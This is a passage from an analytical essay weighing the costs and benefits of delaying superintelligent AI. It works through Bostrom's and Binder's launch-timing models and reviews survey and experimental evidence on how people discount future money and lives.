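The physicist Damon Binder has a simpler model, to which the post on pauses refers its readers. Its planner wants only to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a good future. A successful launch of a superintelligent AI secures that future, a failed one kills everyone, and until the launch people face a background risk of extinction. If P is the chance that a launch succeeds and h is the background risk per year, the planner should keep waiting as long as

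(yearly increase in P)/P > h

Waiting a little longer raises the chance of success by the proportion on the left and lowers the chance of surviving until the launch by the proportion on the right. She should launch when the two are equal.

If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, as in the earlier timing example, the best waits are the same as before, because h takes the place of the discount rate ρ. The best wait is 29 years if h is 0.1% and ten years if h is about 0.8%. At 3% she should launch at once, because P initially rises by only about 2.6% of its value a year. If natural causes were the only background danger, and h equalled the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, the best wait would be about 93 years. Only dangers that the AI would remove belong in h, because the rest continue after the launch.

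Binder's rule has no discount rate. A planner who discounts the benefit and places no value on life before the launch can add her discount rate to h, the background risk. If that risk is 0.1%, a discount rate of 1.5% cuts the best wait from 29 years to four.

Under the rule, a safety improvement could also backfire. A government that fears war may set h to its own risk of destruction, which is higher than humanity's risk of extinction, and so accept a more dangerous AI launch. If a new safety technique lowers the launch risk below the government's limit but not below the limit based on humanity's risk, the government launches too early.

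*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, draft) finds that competing teams may spend less on safety than a planner would. They do better when trust is high or the leading team is far ahead, because the leader can then be careful and still win.

Another model of waiting, *With the future of the world in your hands*, compares the value of a person's time with how quickly more thinking improves her chance of making the right choice. The 6.77 years of thinking recommended in its title depend on how fast she is assumed to learn.

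### Learning from gradual adoption

A society can also adopt a technology in some places before others and watch what happens. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models this for a new technology that makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may cause serious harm. In the model, society learns about the danger over time, and the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster.

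To see why learning favours a slow start, suppose that a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a visible disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to 27%. Regulators can then allow it in places where a failure would do more damage.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that a higher growth rate makes slower adoption optimal if the possible damage from the technology is large and grows with its productivity. Under that assumption, a more productive version brings more benefit but also does more harm if it fails.

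The online appendix to Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) gives a formula for how much damage society should risk. The formula includes the difference between the discount rate and the new technology's growth rate. The acceptable damage is lower when the old technology is improving quickly, since people then lose less by keeping it. For a ten-year delay, this approach suggests allowing low-risk uses during the decade instead of banning all uses until it ends.

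The economist Joshua Gans argues that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance. That is plausible for damage that society survives. But liability and gradual adoption are not enough if the first serious failure could cause extinction, because nobody would be left to pay compensation or learn from the mistake.

### Paying for safety with money or time

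Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much people should be willing to spend on safety. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that risk could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones tries, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

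Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison makes the sums look less extravagant but doesn't show that spending on AI safety would be as effective. Estimates of the value of a life are based on people's actual choices about risk, while the size of the AI danger and the effect of the spending are guesses. In a Stanford GSB article (2026), Jones says he can't name the right figure but thinks it is "way bigger" than current spending.

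Delaying a technology can also reduce risk, and Jones's figure of $100,000 for each percentage point of risk avoided can be used to compare the lost income with the added safety. Suppose a technology would add one percentage point to yearly growth. A ten-year delay would leave incomes about 10% lower than without the delay, even after the technology arrived. For someone with forty years left to live, the losses would add up to about 2.3 years of income when discounted at 2%, or 3.5 years with no discounting. To justify those losses, the delay would have to cut the risk of death by roughly two percentage points with discounting, or three without.

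## What a delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence. Over ten years that adds up to about 620 million deaths, equal to 7.6% of the world's population. (The death rate of 2021, a pandemic year, would give about 680 million.)

A delay causes only the deaths that the technology would have prevented. For a technology that could arrive now, a ten-year delay would cause at most roughly 620 million deaths, and only if the technology would have prevented every death in every country from its first day. Some opponents of an AI pause say that a ten-year setback to medicine could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people alive today. That would be 274,000 deaths a day, 60% more than now. The claim might hold for a later decade. If new treatments would have arrived in 2060, a delay to 2070 would affect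 deaths in the 2060s, when people alive today will be much older and more of them will die each year.

New medicines need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world, as Bostrom notes when he discusses AI systems just short of superintelligence. A slow rollout postpones the deaths caused by a delay but doesn't prevent them. If a treatment takes 15 years to reach everyone whenever it arrives, a ten-year delay still means that each patient gets it ten years later. The share of deaths that the technology can prevent matters more. If it can prevent half of them, a ten-year delay leads to about 310 million deaths that it could have prevented, and if it can prevent a tenth, about 62 million.

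If a failed launch would kill everyone, each percentage point of risk adds about 82 million expected deaths. A ten-year delay then saves more existing people than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than about 7.6 percentage points, or 3.8 points if the technology can prevent only half of all deaths. But a death count leaves out how much longer each person would have lived. Curing an 85-year-old's cancer may give her five more years, while reversing her ageing might give her centuries.

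### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom measures the effect of a delay in years of life. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a healthy person who refuses to play stays healthy. He compares it instead to surgery on a heart patient who will die within months without it. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

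His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

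(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. Bostrom later wrote, in the online discussion of the paper, that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis would be misleading, since the model leaves out so much.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would fall to 33%. Even with the full 1,400 years, discounting at 3% a year lowers it sharply, to 44%, because a life expectancy of 40 years is then worth about 18 years today and one of 1,400 years is worth only 33.

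The threshold also depends on whether a long life is worth as much per year as a short one. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it at once. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a formula in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Without discounting, 1,400 years are then worth 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times, and the threshold falls to 93%. The exponent comes from health-economics research on how people value length of life, and nobody knows whether it holds for lives of a thousand years.

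### The best length of wait

In Bostrom's next model, people can choose when to launch. The risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, but people go on dying while they wait. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here t* is the best delay in years and p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. The yearly death rate before the launch is m₀, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, and the rate after a successful launch is m₁, 1/1,400. As before, ρ is pure time preference, and ln is the natural logarithm. The speed of safety progress is r, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

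The formula comes from asking whether one more year of waiting is worthwhile. During that year, people enjoy another year of ordinary life and safety research removes a share r of the remaining risk p. But the chance of a successful launch loses value at the rate m₀ + ρ, because some people die before it and the rest discount it for coming later. The gains and losses are equal when

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

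The best delay is the time it takes for the risk to fall from p₀ to this level. With no discounting and 10% yearly progress, the level is 18.6%. After ten years, 35% of the original risk remains, so ten years is the best delay if the risk starts at about 53%. At that starting risk, people's life expectancy would be 652 years with an immediate launch and 896 years with a launch after ten years.

The table shows the best delays that Bostrom reports when the risk falls by 10% a year.

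| Risk today | No discounting | ρ = 3% | ρ = 3%, later life twice as good | The same, with long lives worth less per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 17.8 years | 13.2 years | 14.4 years |

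A ten-year wait is best only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate speed. With a starting risk of 50% and no discounting, people should launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting reduces it too little. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years, by which time most of the risk has gone. For the same starting risk, the best wait peaks at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

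The model is close to the rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), but it uses a person's risk of death instead of humanity's risk of extinction. Because of this difference, Binder warns that selfish actors have reason to accept riskier launches than humanity does. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, someone with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying should launch once it reaches about 19%, while a planner who worries only about a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction should wait until it is below 1%.

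### When discounting lengthens the wait

In the table, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay if life after the launch is longer but no better. Discounting reduces the value of the distant extra years far more than that of the next few decades, so an impatient person has less to gain from a launch and almost as much to lose.

If life after the launch is also better, the improvement starts the next day, and an impatient person dislikes putting it off. The next table shows how high today's risk must be for a ten-year delay to be best, again with the risk falling by 10% a year.

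| ρ | Later life longer but no better | Later life longer and twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 54% |
| 1.5% | 48% | 63% |
| 3% | 43% | 71% |
| 5% | 39% | 79% |

In the middle column, impatient people accept a ten-year wait at lower levels of risk than patient people do. In the last column, the risk must be higher for impatient people than for patient people before they will wait that long. The effect of discounting reverses when later life is better by more than (m₀ − m₁)/r, which is 23% in this example. If safety research reduced the risk by 1% a year, later life would have to be 3.4 times as good for the effect to reverse.

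Even if life after the launch would be infinitely good, people should keep waiting while the risk is above 34%, assuming ρ = 3% and 10% yearly progress in safety. Their aim is then to maximise their chance of reaching that life, and another year of safety research raises this chance by more than deaths and discounting lower it.

### The death rate in the model

Bostrom's model probably overstates the danger of waiting. With a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, 22% of people die within ten years, almost three times the 7.6% implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. A constant rate puts too many deaths in the early years. People have about 40 years left on average, but most of them are young or middle-aged, and few of those will die in the next decade.

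If the formula uses the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year and no discounting, people should wait until the risk falls to 6.4% instead of 18.6%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 19. Ten years becomes the best delay when the starting risk is roughly 20%, instead of 53%. The right answer lies somewhere between these figures, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

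The same correction reduces how much a ten-year wait must lower the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose a launch after ten years would still carry a 10% risk. In Bostrom's model, waiting is better than launching now only if today's risk is above 29%, so the wait must lower the risk by more than 19 percentage points. With actual death rates, a reduction of about 6 points is enough. Someone who accepts everything else in the model should therefore be much more willing to wait than its tables suggest.

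### A short pause once the system exists

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate, but safety research may go faster once researchers can study the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into two phases. The first lasts until someone could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the second is a deliberate pause before deployment.

He assumes that researchers make very rapid progress early in the pause because they can run the finished system under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with their work. Progress slows once they have solved the easy problems. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls as follows.

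| Length of pause | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 4 months | 35% |
| 16 months | 26% |
| 6.3 years | 20% |
| 10 years | 19% |

The best pause in this scenario is about 16 months. The next nine years would lower the risk by only seven more percentage points. The eight scenarios differ in how long AGI takes to build and how fast safety improves, but the best pause is never longer than 6.3 years, even if the risk starts at 99%.

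These results led him to recommend moving quickly towards AGI and then slowing down before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is ten years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI exists. Waiting the ten years and then pausing for 16 months lowers the risk to about 16%. But if people could skip the ten years and start the pause today, doing so would be better under the model, even with a 26% risk at launch. This is hard to accept given that the model has 22% of people dying in those ten years. The recommendation also depends on a burst of safety progress during the pause, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements.

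Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows the risk in advance. In this version, researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth, and riskier systems fail these tests more often. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and wait longer after bad ones. This policy beats any fixed delay, including ten years, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

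### Age, health and who counts most

An 85-year-old with heart failure can't wait as long as a healthy student. The table shows the results of Bostrom's formula for people with different life expectancies, assuming a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year and no discounting.

| Years left without the technology | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 60 | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 4.3 years |
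| 10 | 4 months |
| 5 | None |

The real differences are probably larger. A healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying stays far below 1% a year for decades, so she should wait much longer than the table suggests. People whose lives are going badly also have reason to prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people do, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

Many people think policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since sick, old and poor people would benefit most from one. Although poor countries have younger populations, their life expectancy is so much lower that the average person there still has fewer years left than the average person in a rich country.

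The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. A 90-year-old has little time left but has already had a long life. On one view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, while living far beyond that age adds little. The young then have the strongest claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of the normal lifespan that the old have had. The best delay is therefore significantly longer on this view.

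Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill, lonely or in pain, and his model assumes that medicine will restore their health. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how much risk a young person should bear to make that possible.

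### How a pause could backfire

The models assume that one person can set the launch date. Companies or governments would have to carry out a real pause, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm.

A delay could increase the danger from AI itself. Development might continue in secret or move to less careful companies and countries. A pause that exempted national security could shift the work to the military, with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving while AI development stopped, progress could be very sudden when the pause ended. The world would also spend longer exposed to the dangers of existing AI systems, and to other dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced.

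Other items on the list are political. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to try again when it mattered. Rules could add paperwork without reducing the real risks. Countries might accuse one another of cheating, and enforcing a worldwide ban could require a dangerous concentration of power. Campaigning for a pause could radicalise some supporters and unite AI companies against regulation. Bostrom does say that an unsuccessful campaign could help by leading governments and companies to fund more safety research instead.

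He gives no probabilities for the dangers he lists, so the list can't settle whether a particular pause is a good idea. The last danger is that a temporary pause becomes permanent, and his model gives some idea of how much that matters. In the example where a ten-year wait raises life expectancy from 652 years to 896, waiting is still better unless the chance that the pause never ends is above about 28%. The risk is well below that for a pause with a firm end date, but perhaps not for one that can end only when every major government agrees.

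### What the model leaves out

Bostrom's critics object most strongly to his decision to count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this restriction a kind of "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour an early launch and then say that they only show where one moral view leads. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future generations for later.

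Bostrom doesn't claim that the view is right. He replied to similar complaints in the online discussion that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it makes sense to study a complicated moral question one part at a time. His earlier work had looked at future generations in the same way. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. Critics responded that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

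This disagreement matters because even slight concern for later generations changes how long a delay is acceptable. One reader proposed supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

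The same reader compared two deals. In the first, a launch has a 32% chance of killing everyone. In the second, it certainly kills 32% of people and gives the rest very long lives. Under the model, the two deals are equally good, and the first is the best choice if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Most people would find the second deal horrifying, yet it leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the second deal treats people very unequally. Those are good reasons to reject the second deal, but they don't make the first one attractive.

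Parents may also want to wait for their children's sake. Bostrom concludes that this makes little difference overall, because a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren, but they may want an earlier one for her. This is reasonable, but it covers only relatives who are already alive, so it leaves out a parent's hope that her children will have families of their own.

Häggström also objects that the model measures wellbeing and mostly leaves out what people want. He expects that the average person would accept less than a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. His stronger point is that patients decide whether to have surgery, whereas an AI company would be operating on everyone, whether or not they agreed. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests that a solid majority of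 the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

With a constant discount rate, as in the earlier timing example, the planned launch date stays the same unless safety progress is slower than expected. This answers another worry from the reader who compared the two deals, that the model would postpone the launch forever because the people alive next year will also have 40 years left. A more realistic worry, which Bostrom raises in a footnote, is that if the decision-makers are always healthy and fairly young, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

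Medicine might also advance without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this could lengthen the best delay considerably. For example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of them would still be alive. In the two-phase scenario described above, with a starting risk of 80%, he finds that the best pause rises from 6.3 years to 18 if the death rate drops to 1/1,400 once AGI exists.

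Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such advances are, even though they could change his main conclusion. They also asked why he left out cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He replied, without giving numbers, that progress in either field would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that longevity research has been slow so far and very few people choose cryonics. In his main tables, he therefore assumes constant death rates until the launch, which again favours launching early.

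### The delays people have proposed

Few people have asked for a delay of exactly ten years. In the shortest delay Bostrom discusses, the leading company uses its head start, which he puts at a few months, for extra safety work. This pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He also suggests that the United States and China could agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

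Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke in September 2026 of an "extra year or two". Häggström had criticised an earlier essay by Amodei for insisting that AI development must press ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global treaty with no end date. They seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, but only after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. A delay under Häggström's condition of majority consent would have no fixed length either.

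The table compares these lengths with a ten-year delay. The figures in the last two columns are upper limits because they are based on the assumption that the technology would prevent every death from the day it arrived.

| Delay | Deaths at today's rate | Cut in extinction risk that would save as many people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 million | 0.2 percentage points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
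| 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 percentage points |

If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, an extra year of delay saves more existing people than die because of the wait whenever the risk is above about 7%. A ten-year delay removes about two thirds of the risk at that rate, so it saves more existing people than an immediate launch if the risk today is above roughly 11%. Ten years may still be longer than necessary, because most of the safety gain comes in the early years.

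An open-ended ban is much harder to justify for people now alive, since nearly all of them would die before it ended. It can still make sense to someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a launch would almost certainly kill everyone. If the risk is 99% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is 58 years with no discounting and 825 years at a 3% discount rate.

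## Experiments and surveys on how people weigh delay

The best launch date depends partly on the discount rate ρ, which is either 0% or 3% in Bostrom's main tables. Economists and psychologists have measured people's impatience for decades, usually by asking them to choose between some money soon and more money later. Most of their estimates are far above 3%.

### Money now or more money later

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in a month, a year or ten years instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100. *Time Discounting* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of such research, converts these answers into yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Most of the impatience concerns the first year, since the increase from $50 after one year to $100 after ten implies a rate of only 7.7% a year.

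People probably didn't have any such rates in mind. Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes another set of Thaler's questions, about waits of three months, one year and three years. The median answers were $30, $60 and $100, so $100 was the typical answer for both a three-year wait and a ten-year wait. Frederick and colleagues add that when researchers ask what sum in n years would equal $100 today, people very often say $100 times n. That rule of thumb produces a discount rate of 32% over five years and 23% over ten, regardless of how the person feels about waiting.

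The amount at stake also changes the answers. Over one year, Thaler's respondents wanted $60 in place of $15, but only $4,000 in place of $3,000, which lowers the annual discount rate from 139% to 29%. The answers depend on when people expect to receive the item as well. In a 1988 experiment by George Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to get it at once, while people who expected it at once wanted $126 to wait a year. If the same holds for a new technology, people who already count on having it soon will demand much more to accept a delay than others would pay to speed it up.

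Armin Falk and colleagues surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries for their Global Preferences Survey (2018). Respondents chose between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months, and rated their own willingness to give something up now for a later benefit. Patience varied between countries and even more within them. The survey is good for comparing people's patience, but we can't infer much from a one-year choice about how they would value a benefit ten years away.

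In *Individual discount rates* (2025), Matousek, Havranek and Irsova pooled the experimental estimates and found signs of publication bias against unintuitive results. A researcher who finds that people would rather wait, even for no extra money, may suspect a mistake and leave the result out. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks normal and is published, so the published average is too high. After correcting for this bias, they estimated an average discount rate of 33% a year.

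Even the corrected figure is an average over very different experiments. Percoco and Nijkamp (2009), in *Estimating individual rates of discount*, compared 44 studies and found that a study's design has a decisive effect on the rate it produces. They concluded that researchers can't safely apply an average from these studies to a new setting.

### Choices with large sums of real money

Many of these experiments use small or imaginary sums, but Warner and Pleeter (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, estimated discount rates from decisions about large, real ones. In the early 1990s, while shrinking its armed forces, the US government offered more than 65,000 people a choice between a lump sum and a yearly payment. One enlisted member with nine years of service was offered $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. At the 7% interest rate of the time, the yearly payments had a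 present value of more than $37,000.

The lump sum and the yearly payments were equally good for someone who discounted at about 17.5% a year. Over 90% of enlisted personnel and more than half of officers took the lump sum, which saved the government $1.7 billion. The yearly payments weren't adjusted for inflation, which had been running at 4.2%, so the break-even rate in real terms was nearer 13%, which is still high.

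The military later offered long-serving members a choice between $30,000 in cash and a more generous pension, and the results were quite different from those of the drawdown. *Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness* (Simon, Warner and Pleeter, 2015) estimated discount rates of about 7% for enlisted personnel and 2% to 4.3% for officers. The Institute for Defense Analyses considers this choice the better guide to future retirement decisions, because people made it voluntarily and with years of warning. The drawdown may have shown how much people want cash when they are about to lose a job.

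### Present bias

Many people are impatient about waiting at all but much less so about waiting longer. They prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but they also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The economist David Laibson helped to popularise a simple formula for this pattern, known as present bias. A benefit today has a weight of 1, and a benefit t years from now has a weight of

β × δᵗ

The factor β is below 1 and applies to everything that isn't immediate, however long the wait. In this formula δ is the share of value left after each further year, so a δ of 0.97 means a loss of about 3% a year. (The Ramsey equation uses the same letter for the yearly rate itself.)

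With β at 0.7, $110 tomorrow feels like $77, so a person choosing between that and $100 now takes the $100. If both payments are moved thirty days later, they feel like $77 and $70, and she prefers to wait the extra day for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she will change her mind, a kind of reversal that Strotz analysed.

If a person's β is 0.7 and δ is 0.97, a benefit one year away keeps 68% of its value for them, and a benefit ten years away keeps 52%. An economist measuring this person's discount rate would get 39% over one year but 6.6% over ten years. Applying the one-year rate to a decade would leave only 2% of the value instead of 52%.

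It also matters when the wait starts. This person would accept a ten-year delay beginning today only if it nearly doubled the benefit. But if the technology can't arrive before 2030 anyway, β reduces its value equally whether it comes in 2030 or 2040. She would accept the extra ten years for a benefit about 36% larger, as would someone with no present bias for whom each year of delay reduces the value by 3%.

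Some researchers doubt that present bias explains the data. Frederick and colleagues plotted the results of many studies and found that average discount rates fall as the wait gets longer, but the trend vanished when they left out waits of a year or less. Daniel Read found in 2001 that his subjects discounted three consecutive eight-month waits more in total than a single two-year wait, although they were no more impatient about the first eight months than about the last. If splitting a wait has the same effect over longer periods, people might resist ten one-year extensions of a pause more than a single ten-year pause.

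Rubinstein, in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, is also sceptical and calls the link between findings on pigeons and human behaviour "rather tenuous". In one of his experiments, 54% of students preferred $997 on 1 November to $1,000 on 1 December. When he made these the last payments in two series of four similar payments, one starting in March and the other in April, only 34% preferred the earlier series. Present bias should have made the earlier series more attractive, because it included the nearest payment.

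### Why these rates are a poor guide to ten years

Here is what the measured rates would leave of a benefit after ten years. (Thaler's rate compounds continuously and the others once a year.)

| Source of the rate | Rate per year | Value left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Matousek and colleagues, corrected average | 33% | 6% |
| Thaler, $15 now or more in ten years | 19% | 15% |
| Warner and Pleeter, break-even rate | 17.5% | 20% |
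| Simon and colleagues, enlisted personnel | 7% | 51% |
| Simon and colleagues, officers | 2% to 4.3% | 66% to 82% |

No government could sensibly use the rates at the top of the table. At 33% a year, preventing one death now would count as much as preventing 17 in ten years, and preventing a cancer in thirty years would count about one five-thousandth as much as preventing one today. In the earlier timing example, where the risk falls by 10% a year, a planner with this rate would launch as soon as the chance of failure fell below 73%.

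Such rates are hard to take at face value because people can borrow and save. Someone who can borrow at 7% and earn 33% by waiting would do better to wait and borrow for whatever she needs now, however impatient she is. People who take the early money anyway may be unable to borrow, or may not have thought of it. Jerry Hausman's 1979 study of people buying air conditioners fits the first explanation. Households with incomes under $10,000 seemed to discount future savings on electricity at 39% a year, compared with 8.9% for those earning between $25,000 and $35,000. However, a later study of a hypothetical energy-saving device found that income had no significant effect on discount rates.

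Distrust of later payments also affects people's choices. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people in the Netherlands 100 florins now or 110 in a month, and 82% took the money now. When they offered a 50% chance of each amount instead, only 39% preferred the earlier one. Much of the appeal of immediate money seems to be its certainty, which it loses when both payments are risky.

Frederick and colleagues illustrate several of these problems with a 1989 experiment. Subjects were asked to imagine that they had come to collect their earnings from a "financially solid" institute, were told it was short of funds, and had to say how much they would want if they were paid later instead. The subjects had lived through three-digit inflation and may also have expected to be richer later. Their answers implied discount rates of 9% to 60%, but possibly none of this was pure time preference.

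Thaler's ten-year question is unusual. Many experiments cover a few months or a year, and applying their results to a decade requires a strong assumption. The later military choice is probably the best of this evidence for judging a planned delay, since people had time to think about a large sum and trusted their employer to exist when the pension fell due. But it still measures how people value money, and inflation, loans and rising incomes complicate that measurement.

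Parfit suggested a different reason for discounting one's own future. If a woman will keep few of her present hopes, loves and ideals in thirty years, it may be rational for her to care less about the person she will be then. If people discount for this reason, those who expect to change more should be more impatient. Shane Frederick tested this by asking people how similar they would be in five years to their present selves and comparing the answers with their discount rates for money. He found no relationship. This suggests that the measured rates have some other cause, but it doesn't refute Parfit, who was describing what people may reasonably do, not what they actually do.

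### Health compared with money

People seem to discount health and money at different rates, so a rate measured for one may not apply to the other. Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, compared choices about money, health and the environment. People discounted gains more than losses in all three. They discounted environmental outcomes much like money, but they discounted health gains more than money gains and health losses less than money losses. The meta-analysis *Individual Discount Rates* also reports that people are less patient about health than about money.

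The wording of a question about a delayed cure could therefore affect the answer. A patient might be told that a treatment will restore her health in ten years instead of now, which presents the cure as a gain, or that she will be ill for another ten years, which presents the wait as a loss. The facts are the same, but judging by Hardisty and Weber's results, she will probably seem more impatient if she hears the first description.

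Economists have also used the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs to estimate how much those workers value their later years. Someone who discounts her future heavily sees less to lose in risking an early death. In 1989, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore estimated workers' discount rate at about 11% a year. Using other statistical methods on the same data, they later got about 2%, and then a range of 1% to 14%. Across that range, a year of life ten years away is worth between 90% and 27% as much as a year now. These estimates are relevant because they measure how people discount years of life rather than dollars, but they are too imprecise to show whether Bostrom's 3% is reasonable.

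### Lives saved at different dates

None of this shows how people weigh delay when the benefits go to someone else. Frederick (2006) treats that as a separate question in *Valuing future life and future lives*.

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked Americans directly about saving other people's lives, using telephone surveys conducted between 1990 and 1991. Respondents chose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, and were told that the government could afford only one. One would save 100 lives now, and the other would save more, such as 200, later. The interviewers then made the rejected programme more attractive and asked again. The researchers varied the numbers to estimate how many later lives the median respondent considered equal to one life now.

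| Wait | Later lives equal to one life now | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3.1 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

The median respondent gave a life ten years from now about a third of the weight of a present one. The 11.2% rate is nearly four times the 3% that Wilson considered implausible. Most of the discounting comes early, as it did for money in Thaler's study. Between the fifth and tenth years, the implied rate is only about 5.6% a year.

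Respondents disagreed widely. *Discounting Human Lives*, a plainer account of the same surveys from Resources for the Future, reports that 38% of people would save 100 lives now rather than 4,000 in 25 years, while about 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people. Respondents discounted money at about 10% a year over ten years, close to their rate for lives. People who were impatient about one tended to be impatient about the other.

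The reasons people gave for choosing to save lives sooner suggest that much of their preference wasn't pure time preference. Cropper and colleagues asked people who had chosen the earlier programme every time why they had done so. For waits of five and ten years, 23% said that technological progress would make it possible to save people in the future, and 11% said that the future is uncertain. In effect, these people didn't accept that the later programme was the only way to save the later lives. Another 21% said that one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference.

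Self-interest seems to have played only a small part. Forty percent of people in the national survey said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they were no more likely than others to choose the earlier programme. Older people did discount more, by about one percentage point for every ten years of age. Cropper and colleagues warn that a 12- to 15-minute interview is an imperfect way to ask about such hard choices, and that the order of the questions slightly affected the answers.

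They also asked about the ages of the people saved, which matters because many of those who die during a ten-year delay will be old. The median respondent thought that saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving seven or eight 60-year-olds, a much bigger difference than their remaining years of life would justify. Older and younger respondents both held this view. It conflicts with Bostrom's view that extra years are worth as much to the old as to the young if medicine restores their health, though the survey didn't ask respondents to assume such medicine. Anyone who shared the median respondent's view would find a delay easier to accept than Bostrom's model implies.

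### Asking about generations instead of dates

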